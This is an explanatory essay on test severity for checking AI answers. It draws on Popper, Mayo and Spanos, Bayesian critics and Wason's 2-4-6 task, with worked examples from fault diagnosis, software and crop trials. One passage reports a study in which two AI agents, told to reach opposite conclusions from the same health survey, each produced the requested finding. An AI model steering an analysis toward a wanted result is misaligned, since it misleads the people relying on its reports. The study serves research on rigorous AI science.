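# Severity of tests for AI answers: checks that would pass even if the answer were false

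## What a passed check shows about an answer

A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Karl Popper made attempted refutation the core of scientific method in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos later developed a way to calculate severity. The idea applies to any test of any claim. It is relevant to AI because AI systems now propose answers that few people can judge from the reasoning alone, and often propose, in the same reply, the experiment or program run to confirm them.

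The simplest case is an AI that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) calls such a system an "Oracle". Its operators confine it so that it can affect the outside world only through answers on a single channel. Confinement does not ensure that the answers are true. People consult an Oracle on questions they cannot settle themselves, so they will have trouble verifying an answer by following the argument for it. They may still be able to read the result of a check, such as a number on a gauge. But if the AI also drafted the check, they rely on it both for the answer and for the assurance that the check bears on that answer.

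### A cause and a test for it

Suppose a bank's online service slows down and an engineer asks an AI for the cause. The AI answers that Tomcat01, one of the servers running the bank's Java programs, is short of memory. It adds that the engineer can confirm this by checking whether the monitoring software marked Tomcat01's memory reading as abnormal during the slowdown. The engineer checks and finds that it did.

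Measurements on a real system suggest that this pass is almost no evidence for the answer. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied ten days of monitoring data from a banking system with 136 incidents, whose true causes are known because experimenters injected the faults. The monitoring rule compares each reading with the few minutes before it and marks anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Tomcat01's memory rises and falls every five minutes as Java clears out data it no longer needs, and a five-minute baseline misses the full range of that cycle. The rule therefore marked the memory reading in 97% of the ten-minute windows in which nothing was wrong, so the engineer's check would almost always have passed even without a fault.

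The same data misled Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In one incident it blamed Tomcat01 after noting its high memory use, but the fault was in another component, IG02. Across 640 attempts at 80 incidents, the model justified its choice by the size of the abnormal readings 76% of the time. The component at fault had the largest abnormal reading in only 8% of the full set of incidents.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

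A check can make two kinds of error. In a false pass, a false answer passes, and in a false rejection, a true answer fails. False rejections are easy to overlook in the memory example, but *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they arise. Some readings are always near the top of their range, so they never cross an upper threshold, and a server that really is in trouble shows nothing unusual.

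The false-pass rate is the probability that a check passes although the answer is false in a stated way. The false-rejection rate is the probability that it fails although the answer is true. The way has to be stated because a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways, and the check may catch some of them better than others. Lee and colleagues' 97% comes from periods with no fault anywhere, so it only approximates the rate the engineer needs, which is how often the software marks Tomcat01's memory when the fault is in another component. For a pass-or-fail check, severity is one minus the false-pass rate.

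Suppose an AI's answers to questions of this kind are true 30% of the time, and a check has a lax version and a strict version. A true answer passes either version 95% of the time. A false answer passes the lax version 80% of the time and the strict version 5% of the time. For 1,000 answers, the counts are as follows.

| Answer | Check | Outcome | Lax check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Passes | Correct pass | 285 | 285 |
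| True | Fails | False rejection | 15 | 15 |
| False | Passes | False pass | 560 | 35 |
| False | Fails | Correct rejection | 140 | 665 |

The lax check passes 845 answers, of which 285 are true, so a pass raises the probability that the answer is true from 0.30 to about 0.34. The strict check passes 320 answers, including the same 285 true ones, so a pass raises the probability to about 0.89. Because the checks differ only in how many false answers they pass, testing them only on true answers cannot show which one is strict.

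In general, with prior probability *p*, true-pass rate *a* and false-pass rate *b*, the probability after a pass is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *b* equals *a*, the fraction reduces to *p*, so a pass provides no evidence. The memory check comes very close to this. Even if the software always marked a genuine memory shortage, a false-pass rate of 97% would raise the engineer's probability only from 0.30 to 0.306. Lee and colleagues also computed the baseline for the same gauge on the same server from the whole fault-free period instead of the preceding five minutes, and the share of quiet windows with a marked reading fell from 97% to 4%. If a true answer still passed 95% of the time, a pass would then raise the engineer's probability from 0.30 to 0.91.

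A lax check is still useful when an answer fails it. The probability that the answer is true then drops from 0.30 to about 0.10, since only 15 of the 155 failing answers are true. But 845 of every 1,000 answers pass, so the check usually gives the uninformative result.

The prior of 0.3 is an illustration, though published results on fault diagnosis put it in a sensible range. Wang and colleagues report that the strongest model in the original study of OpenRCA, a benchmark built on monitoring data from three companies' systems, solved 11.3% of cases. Their own method solves 40.6% to 43.9%. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same prepared summaries of the data, and the models solved 10.5% and 10.6%. These scores count an answer as correct only if every element the question asks for is right, so they understate how often a model gets at least the component right. Outside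 fault diagnosis, *When AI Does Science* (2025) describes an audit of three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos, an autonomous AI scientist. One held up, but three hypotheses are too few to give a rate.

The probability that an answer is correct after it passes a check depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.105, passing the lax check raises that probability to 0.12, and passing the strict one raises it to 0.69. With a prior of 0.44, the same passes raise it to 0.48 and 0.94. So a check that is strict enough for a good diagnostician can leave nearly a one-in-three chance of error with a poor diagnostician.

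### Falsifiable claims, checks that can fail, and severe checks

Being able to fail is a weaker property of a check than severity, although people often cite it to defend a check. Both properties are easy to confuse with falsifiability.

A claim is falsifiable, in Popper's sense, if some possible observation would contradict it. His starting point was that no number of observations can prove a universal statement, while a single reproducible effect can refute one. He allowed that some theories are more falsifiable than others, depending on how much they rule out. Falsifiability belongs to the claim, so a claim can be falsifiable even if nobody has tested it. Whether a check could fail is instead a property of the check, which needs at least one possible result that counts as a failure. Severity is a stronger requirement than either, because the check must be one that would *probably* fail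 if the claim were false.

The memory diagnosis is falsifiable, because the engineer could give Tomcat01 more memory and see the slowdown continue. The check could also fail, because the software left the reading unmarked in 3% of quiet windows. But a false diagnosis would still pass nearly every time. In *Severe Testing*, Deborah Mayo says that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it, and this check does not meet that minimum requirement. Her post on the blog Error Statistics, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, uses Popper's complaint about the psychologist Alfred Adler to distinguish falsifiability from severity. An Adlerian can attribute anything a patient does to an inferiority complex, so although the theory may be logically falsifiable, its defenders never accept any result as a refutation.

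Software gives a cleaner example because the false-pass rate follows from simple probability. If a program crashes in one test run out of ten, an AI might propose a fix and check it by running the test again. The claim that the fix works is falsifiable, and the check can fail, but a fix that does nothing passes a single run 90% of the time. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on concurrent software, calculates that it takes 44 clean runs in a row to reduce that false-pass rate to 1%. A bug that appears in one run out of a hundred requires 458 clean runs, while a test aimed at the bug that triggers it in 30% of runs requires only 13.

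The textbook goes on to mistakenly read 44 clean runs as a 99% probability that the fix is a real improvement. The 99% is the severity of the check. The probability that the fix is real also depends on the prior, and is about 0.98 if 30% of proposed fixes work and about 0.84 if only 5% do. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), a study of tests that pass and fail on unchanged code, notes that when failures cluster, clean stretches run longer than the simple formula predicts, so 44 runs on one quiet machine may be too few.

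The same confusion turns up in how AI research systems assess their own hypotheses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that generate and test scientific hypotheses. It concludes that the systems that check testability at all tend to check whether a hypothesis is specific, falsifiable in principle and tied to a measurable outcome, but seldom whether the system has identified the comparison that would settle the matter. This is a judgement from the literature, and the survey gives no rate. The memory diagnosis would easily pass a check of this kind.

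### Why repeating a check does not make it severe

If one engineer's reading of the memory chart proves little, the natural response is to ask a colleague to repeat it. The colleague also finds the reading marked.

Whether repeating a check helps depends on why false answers pass it. In the crash example they pass by chance, so enough runs will catch them. In the memory example they pass because of a five-minute cycle that persists, so repeating the check doesn't help. With the lax check from the table, if the same false answers pass every time, the probability that the answer is true is 0.34 after three passes, the same as after one. Even if false answers passed independently by chance each time, three passes would raise it only to 0.42.

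*Reproducible Research* (2020) usefully distinguishes reproducing a result, which concerns the integrity of the original analysis, from replicating it, which concerns whether the claim is true. On this account, reproducible results can support incorrect claims. But the distinction gives replication slightly too much credit. A second laboratory can replicate a study by collecting new data and applying the same check, yet learn almost nothing about the claim if the check would pass whether or not the claim was true. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) cites studies of extrasensory perception as an example of invalid conclusions that researchers have reproduced many times.

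Two theoretical results show that a finding can be reproducible without being true. *Openness and Reproducibility* (2018) constructs an estimator that ignores the data's information about the quantity being estimated and always returns the same value for a given sample size, so its results are perfectly reproducible but need not be correct. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018) simulates communities of scientists who propose and compare models. Communities dominated by scientists whose proposals lead to overly complex models reached almost perfect reproducibility but spent little time at the true model.

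Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, produced something similar with AI agents. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. The first reported a small association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported no detectable association (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they seem to, since the second agent's confidence interval, put on the same scale, includes the first agent's estimate. But rerunning either analysis would reproduce its result without showing which choice of sample and adjustments was sound.

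A rerun can confirm a result beyond doubt without testing the explanation for it. *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) gives the example of a machine-learning model that uses data on how items relate to one another and scores higher on a benchmark. The gain may come from the relations themselves, from a change in the model's effective capacity, or from a shortcut in which the relations only identify items. Rerunning the benchmark reproduces the gain whichever explanation is true.

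Releasing the code and results behind an AI's answer does not show whether the experiment could have falsified the hypothesis, as Ding and colleagues note in their survey, even when the release includes everything needed to rerun it. Of the 24 working systems they assessed, 83% had released their code and 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. It would help if more systems released both, since nobody can examine a check that they cannot run.

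A false answer can pass a check for several reasons. Rival answers may predict the same result, or the prediction may allow such a wide range that almost any reading fits it. The check may accept every answer of the right form, or it may repeat the mistake in the answer it is testing. A person or an AI may also have kept the test or the answer because the result was a pass.

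## How error statistics defines and measures severity

Popper proposed his own measure of a test's severity, which compares the probability of the evidence *e* given both the hypothesis *h* and the background knowledge *b* with its probability given *b* alone. The simplest version is the ratio P(*e* | *h*, *b*) / P(*e* | *b*), which is high when the hypothesis makes an otherwise surprising result probable.

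The ratio gives about the right result for the engineer's memory check. It equals the factor by which a pass raises the probability of the diagnosis, which is only 1.02 with the five-minute baseline and about 3 with the baseline taken from the whole fault-free period. But these figures require a count of how often the software marks a server when nothing is wrong, and a scientist testing a universal theory has no such count. Popper held that universal theories have a logical probability of zero. If so, P(*e* | *b*) depends entirely on what the alternatives to the theory predict, and nobody has a full list of those alternatives.

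Mayo (2006) argues in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* that Popper's working rule was weaker than his talk of severe tests suggests. Under the rule, a hypothesis survives if it fits the evidence and none of its existing rivals predicts that evidence. Meeting the rule does not make the evidence improbable if the hypothesis is false, because some alternative, even one nobody has thought of, might fit the evidence equally well. The first hypothesis anyone proposes to explain something would count as the best tested because it has no rivals yet. Popper added that the evidence must come from sincere efforts to overthrow the hypothesis, but conceded that no formula could capture sincerity.

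Popper could urge scientists to test severely but could never show that they had, which Mayo blames on his rejection of induction and insistence on using only deductive logic. Calling a test severe means claiming that it would probably have exposed an error, and no set of observations entails that claim. In her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo recalls a letter in which Popper regretted not having studied statistics.

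### Two conditions and two principles

Mayo and Spanos use statistical models to supply the probabilities that Popper lacked. On their definition, a claim passes a severe test with a given result if two conditions hold:

- the result agrees with the claim;
- if the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well.

Agreement alone is cheap. The marked memory reading agrees with the diagnosis, but the software would have marked it 97% of the time anyway.

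Mayo writes the severity of a claim as SEV(T, x, C), where T is the test, x the result and C the claim. Severity depends on all three, so a test has no single severity, and one result can support one claim well and another badly. For a pass-or-fail check, the only result less favourable than a pass is a fail, so the severity of a pass is one minus the false-pass rate. When the result is a number, severity is the probability that the test would give a less favourable number than the one observed if the claim were false.

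Mayo draws a weak and a strong principle from the definition. The weak principle is a minimum requirement, which the memory check did not meet. It holds that agreement with a claim is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find it. The strong principle adds that a pass is evidence for the claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. Someone who accepts only the weak principle can dismiss a lax check but has no grounds for relying on a strict one. Mayo regards the weak principle as easier to justify, and thinks that readers who stop there can still accept much of her account.

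Mayo illustrates the strong severity principle with her own weight. Before a trip to Britain she weighs herself on three scales, two at home and one at her doctor's office, and all three register the extra three pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book. On her return all three show a gain of four or five pounds. If she had not gained weight, the scales would have to be right about the books but all wrong about her, so she concludes that she has gained weight. She bases this conclusion on what these scales would have shown if one of them were faulty, not on how rarely people err in the long run when they weigh themselves this way. Many statisticians justify tests by that long-run error rate. Mayo does not, although she uses the same error probabilities.

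### One trial, several claims

Suppose an AI answers that a soil treatment raises the yield of a crop, and growers run a trial. The treated plots yield 2 units more on average than the untreated ones, with a standard error of 1, so over many repeated trials the observed gain would vary around the true gain with a standard deviation of 1. Assume this variation is normally distributed. The arithmetic is the same as in Mayo's example of 100 temperature readings of water discharged from a plant.

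The observed gain of 2 agrees with the claim that the true gain exceeds 1. If the claim were false, the true gain would be 1 or less. At a true gain of exactly 1, the observed gain would be one standard error above the truth, and 84% of trials would give a smaller gain. A lower true gain would make a smaller result even more probable, so 84% is the minimum, and the severity of the claim is 0.84.

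For any claim of the form "the gain exceeds *g*", the severity is Φ((observed gain − *g*) / standard error), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The table shows the severity for the observed gain of 2 and, for comparison, for a gain of 3.

| Claim about the true gain | Severity if the observed gain is 2 | Severity if the observed gain is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 0 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
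| Exceeds 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Exceeds 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Exceeds 3 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

With an observed gain of 2 units, the trial is a good test of the claim that the treatment helps at all, but a bad test of the claim that it adds more than 3 units. If the true gain were exactly 3, the trial would have shown a gain larger than 2 in 84% of cases, so a gain of 2 is, if anything, a sign that the true gain is smaller than 3. An AI that had claimed a gain of more than 3 units could cite the trial's statistically significant result, but that result would support only the claim that the treatment helps. The claim that the true gain exceeds the observed gain has a severity of 0.50 at any sample size, so people who treat an observed effect as a minimum are relying on a poorly tested claim.

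Severity values are closely related to confidence limits. Mayo (2018), in *Capability and Severity*, shows that the claim that the true value exceeds its lower 97.5% confidence limit has severity 0.975. In the yield trial that limit is 0.04. One of the reviewers in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) therefore sees no advantage in severity over the confidence interval. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) disagrees, arguing that severity lets the interval be interpreted as an inference and assesses each claim separately. The reviewer is right about the arithmetic, but severity is more convenient for checking an answer, because the checker starts with someone else's claim and wants to know how well the data tested it.

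The severity calculation depends on the statistical model. If the growers put the treatment on their best plots, a gain of 2 could be common even when the treatment does nothing, and the severity of 0.98 would be wrong for the claim that the treatment works. Mayo insists on auditing the model's assumptions before relying on a severity. Even then, she treats a single significant result as only an indication, and she distinguishes the statistical claim that the plots differ from the research claim that the treatment made them differ.

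### Why high power does not support a bold claim

Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. People compute it before seeing the data, to plan a trial. In the yield trial, the null hypothesis is that the treatment adds nothing, and a one-sided test at the 0.025 level rejects it when the observed gain is above 1.96. If the true gain is 3, about 85% of trials will reject the null hypothesis. The observed gain of 2 also leads to rejection, but the claim that the true gain exceeds 3 has a severity of only 0.16. High power to detect a gain of 3 therefore doesn't justify concluding from a rejection that the gain is about 3 or more.

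The reasoning fails because a trial with high power against a gain of 3 will usually succeed if the gain is 3. Most trials would then clear the cut-off comfortably, so a result that barely clears it is lower than a gain that large would usually produce. When the observed result is exactly at the cut-off, the power against a value and the severity of the claim that the true gain exceeds that value add up to one.

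Meichtry (2024), in *Mayo's Post-data Severity Evaluation*, gives an example with an even wider gap between power and severity. A trial with 30 observations and a standard deviation of 2 has a power of 0.984 against an effect of 1.5. The observed effect is 0.7257, just above the cut-off of 0.7157. The claim that the effect exceeds 0 has a severity of 0.977, while the claim that it exceeds 1.5 has a severity of 0.017. Meichtry says that researchers who planned the study around an effect of 1.5 often make the mistake of reporting that they have shown one. Even specialists can confuse power with severity. In The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book, the reviewer admits treating them as the same thing until Mayo pointed out the difference.

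When a test fails to reject, power and severity lead to similar conclusions. Suppose the observed gain had been 1, which is not significant. If the true gain were just above 0, the trial would have given a result larger than 1 only about 16% of the time, so the severity of "the gain is no more than 0" is 0.16. For "no more than 2" the severity is 0.84, and for "no more than 3" it is 0.98. The trial would therefore rule out a large gain but would not show that there is none. An analysis based on power would also rule out a gain of 3, but with a lower figure, 0.85, because it uses the cut-off instead of the actual result.

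Severity is computed at the value stated in the claim, so it doesn't require an estimate of the true effect. The reviewer who prefers confidence intervals therefore seems mistaken in the further worry that severity has the same problems as power computed after the fact, where nobody knows the true effect well enough to plug it in.

In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Carnegie Mellon philosopher Clark Glymour rejects the common description of severity as power recalculated at the observed result. That formula holds when the test has not rejected the null hypothesis. After a rejection, severity is the probability of a smaller result than the observed one, the opposite tail of the distribution. He also shows that if the true value lies exactly at the boundary of the claim, severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. Suppose the growers accept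 every claim whose severity is above 0.95, and the true gain is exactly 1. They will wrongly accept "exceeds 1" in 5% of trials, whether they plant ten plots or ten thousand. To bring that error rate toward zero, they would have to raise the threshold as the sample grows.

Glymour's result is correct but less damaging than it sounds. A threshold of 0.95 is meant to allow a false-pass rate of 5%, and he notes that an ordinary significance test at a fixed level behaves the same way. More data do help when the claim is true by a wide margin. With an observed gain of 2, the severity of the claim that the gain exceeds 1 rises from 0.84 to 0.98 when the standard error falls from 1 to 0.5.

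### When nobody has listed the ways of being false

In the yield trial, the claim is false if the gain is 1 or less, and a calculation at 1 covers every such case. For a scientific theory there is usually no such calculation, and this is critics' main objection to the whole account.

Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, illustrates the objection with theories of gravity. Newton's theory passed a great many tests before anyone thought of general relativity. But the instruments then in use were not precise enough to distinguish the two theories' predictions for those tests. If general relativity is true, the results would very probably have agreed with Newton's theory just as well as they did. So none of them was even a slightly severe test of Newton's theory, even though general relativity did not yet exist.

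It also would not have helped if Newton's theory had passed the tests it failed, such as the one on Mercury's orbit, and general relativity had been discredited. The exponent in the law of gravitation might still vary from place to place and happen to equal 2 in the solar system, where the tests took place. Roberts extends this argument to any universal theory by positing an extra field that is too weak to make a measurable difference in the region where all the tests so far have been done, but that changes everything elsewhere. Further tests could distinguish this alternative from the original theory, because their predictions differ, but the tests already done could not.

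This verdict is partly correct, because Newton's theory is false as a universal theory and most of the tests it passed could not have shown that. But the recipe works just as well against a true theory. So if only severe tests supply evidence, nobody has good evidence for any universal theory.

In *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, the philosopher Soshichi Uchii raises the same difficulty with a much smaller example. A lady says whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and the claim under test is that she is guessing. The alternatives are that she is right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time. If these are equally likely, a single correct judgement has a probability of 0.5 whether or not she is guessing. Uchii overstates the result when he says the two probabilities match for any evidence. Two correct judgements out of two have a probability of 0.25 if she is guessing and about 0.41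 on average across the alternatives. But he is right that the probability of a result "if the claim is false" has no definite value until someone assigns weights to the alternatives.

Mayo requires a test to be severe against each alternative separately. Uchii objects that this changes her definition, and that a tester must now know all the alternatives in advance. Some of her opponents would accept that requirement. *Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of Mayo and Spanos's book of the same name, argues that a well-defined alternative should always be available, because researchers who reject a hypothesis need another model to continue with.

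Mayo answers the objection by testing local claims one at a time. Researchers should credit only the parts of a theory that the test could have found false. The 1919 eclipse expeditions, which measured how far starlight bends near the sun, tested a claim about the size of the deflection and left most of general relativity untested.

She also argues that researchers can find an error without listing every alternative. Work on kuru, a fatal brain disease of the Fore people of New Guinea, overturned the doctrine that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid. The agent survived boiling, ultraviolet light and hospital disinfectants, which destroy viruses and bacteria, but substances that destroy proteins disabled it. If it had contained nucleic acid, at least one of the treatments it survived should have destroyed it.

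Roberts doubts that the local approach avoids the problem even for local claims, because each step towards a more interesting claim adds new ways of being wrong. His example is the eclipse. The narrowest claim is that certain stars appeared about 1.75 seconds of arc out of place on the eclipse plates, compared with plates taken months later. To test it, astronomers need to assume little more than random measurement errors. To say that the light bent by that amount as it passed the sun, they must also assume that nothing else on the way, such as a dust cloud acting as a lens, bent it. To say that light *always* bends by that amount there, they must assume that nothing unusual was happening in the sun's outer atmosphere that day. To say that the sun's gravity was the cause, they must rule out the gases around the sun.

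The philosopher Larry Laudan calls Mayo's approach of testing local hypotheses "balkanization" and thinks it replaces questions about the theory with questions about its fragments. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) repeats a related criticism, that a global theory becomes less probable the more local hypotheses it comprises, even if each has passed a severe test. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.60. Mayo can answer that severity is not meant to measure probability, and that a theory that makes more claims gives testers more chances to find it false. But someone who has to rely on the whole theory will want to know whether all of it is true.

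So the reply works for claims when someone can list the ways they could be false, but it leaves universal theories without severe tests. Many answers that people want to check are claims of the first kind. If Tomcat01 isn't causing the slow bank service, some other component probably is, and an engineer can list the other components and find out how often the software marks Tomcat01's memory when each of them fails. The resulting severity is relative to that list, so a fault outside the system, such as a failure at the bank's network provider, would need its own estimate.

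### Severity as risky prediction

Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to hypotheses, which error statisticians refuse to do. They often compare two hypotheses by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one divided by its probability under the other. Critics such as Mayo say that this comparison leaves out severity, but van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) disagree in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They argue that the error-statistical account neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. They show that a test of specific, risky predictions has a higher expected evidential value, and they therefore count such a test as more severe.

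In the yield trial, a specific prediction that matches the result gets a higher Bayes factor than a vague one. Suppose one AI predicts a gain of exactly 2 units and another predicts a gain between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. The growers observe a gain of 2. This result is about 7.4 times as probable under the specific prediction as under no gain. Under the vague prediction it is only 0.9 times as probable, so the trial slightly favours no gain over the vague prediction, even though the observed gain lies within the predicted range. Severity does not increase with precision in this way. The claim that the gain exceeds 0 has a severity of 0.98, and any narrower claim has a lower severity.

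Mayo (2025), in *My BJPS paper*, finds the Bayesian account of severity puzzling. Its defenders accept the likelihood principle, which holds that once the data are in, all the evidence about a hypothesis lies in the ratio of likelihoods. They also concede to Popper and Mayo that severity matters, but only when a researcher chooses which test to run. Mayo thinks it should also matter when the researcher evaluates the evidence afterwards. She had already argued on Error Statistics that a claim does not pass a severe test merely because the data are more probable under it than under some alternative.

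Her objection has force if the alternative is badly chosen. An observed gain of 2 is about 4.5 times as probable if the true gain is 3 as it is if the true gain is 0, but it is just as probable if the true gain is 1, so it supports 3 over 0 but not over 1. A Bayesian can reply that we should compare more alternatives. If every possible gain is equally probable beforehand, the probability that the true gain exceeds 3, given the data, is 0.16, which is also the severity of that claim. In simple one-sided problems, the two schools can therefore reach the same number and still disagree about what it measures. Mayo acknowledges this kind of agreement and credits the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys with noticing it.

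The two accounts do not always give the same number. If an analyst tries many hypotheses and reports the one that fits best, the Bayes factor for that hypothesis is the same as if it had been the only one tried, but the probability of finding some impressive fit by chance is higher. The two accounts disagree most sharply about whether such selection changes the evidence. Mayo thinks that a method that ignores error probabilities is still subject to the higher error rates that selection produces.

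## Predictions that rival answers share

Error statisticians and Bayesians agree that passing a check is poor evidence for an answer if a rival answer would almost certainly have passed it too. A rival answer is a different answer to the same question, and it must be false if the AI's answer is true.

In a discriminating test, the answer and its rivals predict different results. Suppose the engineer at the bank has narrowed the cause of the slow service to three possibilities: Tomcat01 is short of memory, Tomcat01 has a failing disk, or the fault is in IG02. The AI favours the first and proposes three checks. The table shows the result each answer predicts for each check.

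| Check | Tomcat01 is short of memory (the AI's answer) | Tomcat01 has a failing disk | IG02 is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tomcat01's memory reading marked as abnormal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the service recover if traffic bypasses Tomcat01? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the service recover if Tomcat01 gets more memory? | Yes | No | No |

The AI's answer predicts a yes for every check, so an engineer needs the other two columns to tell the checks apart. Suppose the three causes are equally likely beforehand, each "yes" means a 95% chance of a yes, and each "no" means a 5% chance. A marked memory reading then leaves the probability of the AI's answer at 0.33. A recovery after bypassing Tomcat01 raises it to only 0.49, because that result nearly rules out IG02 but doesn't count against the failing disk. A recovery after adding memory raises it to 0.90.

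So a test can distinguish between some rival answers but not others. The bypass check is still useful, because the probability of the AI's answer would drop to about 0.05 if the service stayed slow. These figures all assume that the true cause is among those listed.

In John Platt's "strong inference", the classic statement of this approach, scientists write down several rival hypotheses and then design experiments that will each exclude at least one. Fa and Culjak apply similar reasoning to AI agents. When an agent writes software, running each version weeds out wrong programs, so the options narrow with every attempt. They argue that an agent reanalysing a fixed dataset tends to add plausible explanations faster than it removes them, because only new measurements designed to tell them apart would remove any.

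### The 2-4-6 task

People often choose tests that cannot distinguish between rival answers, even when testing is easy. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 study of 29 people. Wason told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. The participants proposed other sets of three numbers, heard whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. If they were wrong, they could continue, for up to 45 minutes.

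A natural first guess is "even numbers rising by two". Someone with this guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would hear "yes" both times. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the real rule, so the answer would be "yes" whether or not the guess was correct. These tests therefore have a false-pass rate of 100% and a severity of zero, no matter how many are run.

The triple 1, 2, 3 is a discriminating test. The guess predicts a "no", but the rule gives a "yes", which refutes the guess. A triple that doesn't fit the guess doesn't always expose the error, though. For 6, 4, 2 the guess predicts a "no", and the answer is "no" because the numbers are decreasing. If a participant wrote down three different numbers in random order, only one order in six would be increasing, so about five in six of these tests would agree with the false guess. Repeating the test helps because this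 agreement is due to chance. Ten random triples would all miss the error only about 16% of the time.

Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first try, and 21 found it eventually. The six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. The 1.79 figure comes from just six people, so it is not very precise.

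### When a confirming test can refute a guess

Psychologists called this preference for confirming tests "confirmation bias" and treated it as irrational. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that the preference is often reasonable. They distinguished positive tests, which try a case that should fit if the guess is right, from negative tests, which try a case that should not. A positive test can still refute a guess, depending on how the guess and the truth overlap, as Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) set out in *FALSIFYBENCH*. The table applies their analysis to triples of numbers.

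| Relation of guess to rule | Guess | Rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers rising by two | Increasing | Never | Yes: 1, 2, 3 fits the rule |
| Too broad | Increasing | Even numbers rising by two | Yes: 1, 2, 3 breaks the rule | Never |
| Partly overlapping | All even | Increasing | Yes: 6, 4, 2 breaks the rule | Yes: 1, 2, 3 fits the rule |
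| Nothing in common | Decreasing | Increasing | Yes, every time | Yes: 1, 2, 3 fits the rule |

Positive tests, which try cases that fit the guess, can't refute it in Wason's task because his rule was broader than the guess his example suggested. If he had swapped the guess and the rule, participants who used only positive tests would have refuted their guess quickly, while those who tried only decreasing numbers would never have refuted it.

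The same asymmetry applies to answers about the world. Suppose an AI answers that a soil treatment raises yields only on clay, when it actually works on every soil. Every trial on clay will pass, and growers will discover the mistake only if they try another soil. If the AI instead answers that the treatment works on every soil, when it works only on clay, growers who test the answer as stated will soon see a trial fail on sand. A check that only looks for a predicted success can therefore be severe against an answer that claims too much, but it has no severity against one that claims too little.

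In the memory check, the engineer also guessed too narrowly, assuming that the monitoring software marks Tomcat01's memory only when the server is short of it. Looking at more slowdowns is a positive test of that assumption, and it will keep passing. The negative test is to look at an hour when nothing was wrong, which would expose the mistake almost immediately and requires only old monitoring records. Fa and Culjak are therefore too strict in suggesting that only new measurements can separate rival answers. Existing data can do it if the rival answers predict different things about a part that nobody has examined.

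### Language models in rule-discovery games

Two research teams have turned Wason's task into games for language models. In the version by Jhaveri and colleagues, each game starts with three whole numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of three. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule. It gets no feedback on its guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is the hidden rule. To classify each triple as a positive or negative test, the researchers had a second model translate the first model's latest guess into a short program, then ran the triple through it.

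The experiment covered eleven models, counting each of the three sizes of Qwen3 twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. Each model played 80 games under each set of instructions. With Wason's original instructions, success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and every model proposed more positive tests than negative ones. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode proposed seven positive tests for every negative one.

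The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed to help people with the task. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the previous triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. The Dual-Goal prompt asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, where MED is everything that is not DAX. The feedback therefore labels each triple as DAX or MED, never as wrong.

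Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the average rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models with a reasoning mode, not for all eleven. The averages below come from the paper's results for each model.

| Models | Original instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
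| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The Dual-Goal prompt made success less likely for the models without reasoning. For the models with reasoning, most of the gain came from rules about positive and negative numbers, where average success rose from 14% to 72%. On rules about properties such as being prime or a cube, average success fell from 65% to 57%. So the prompt may have helped partly by drawing these models' attention to a kind of rule they had overlooked, and not only by making them test more severely.

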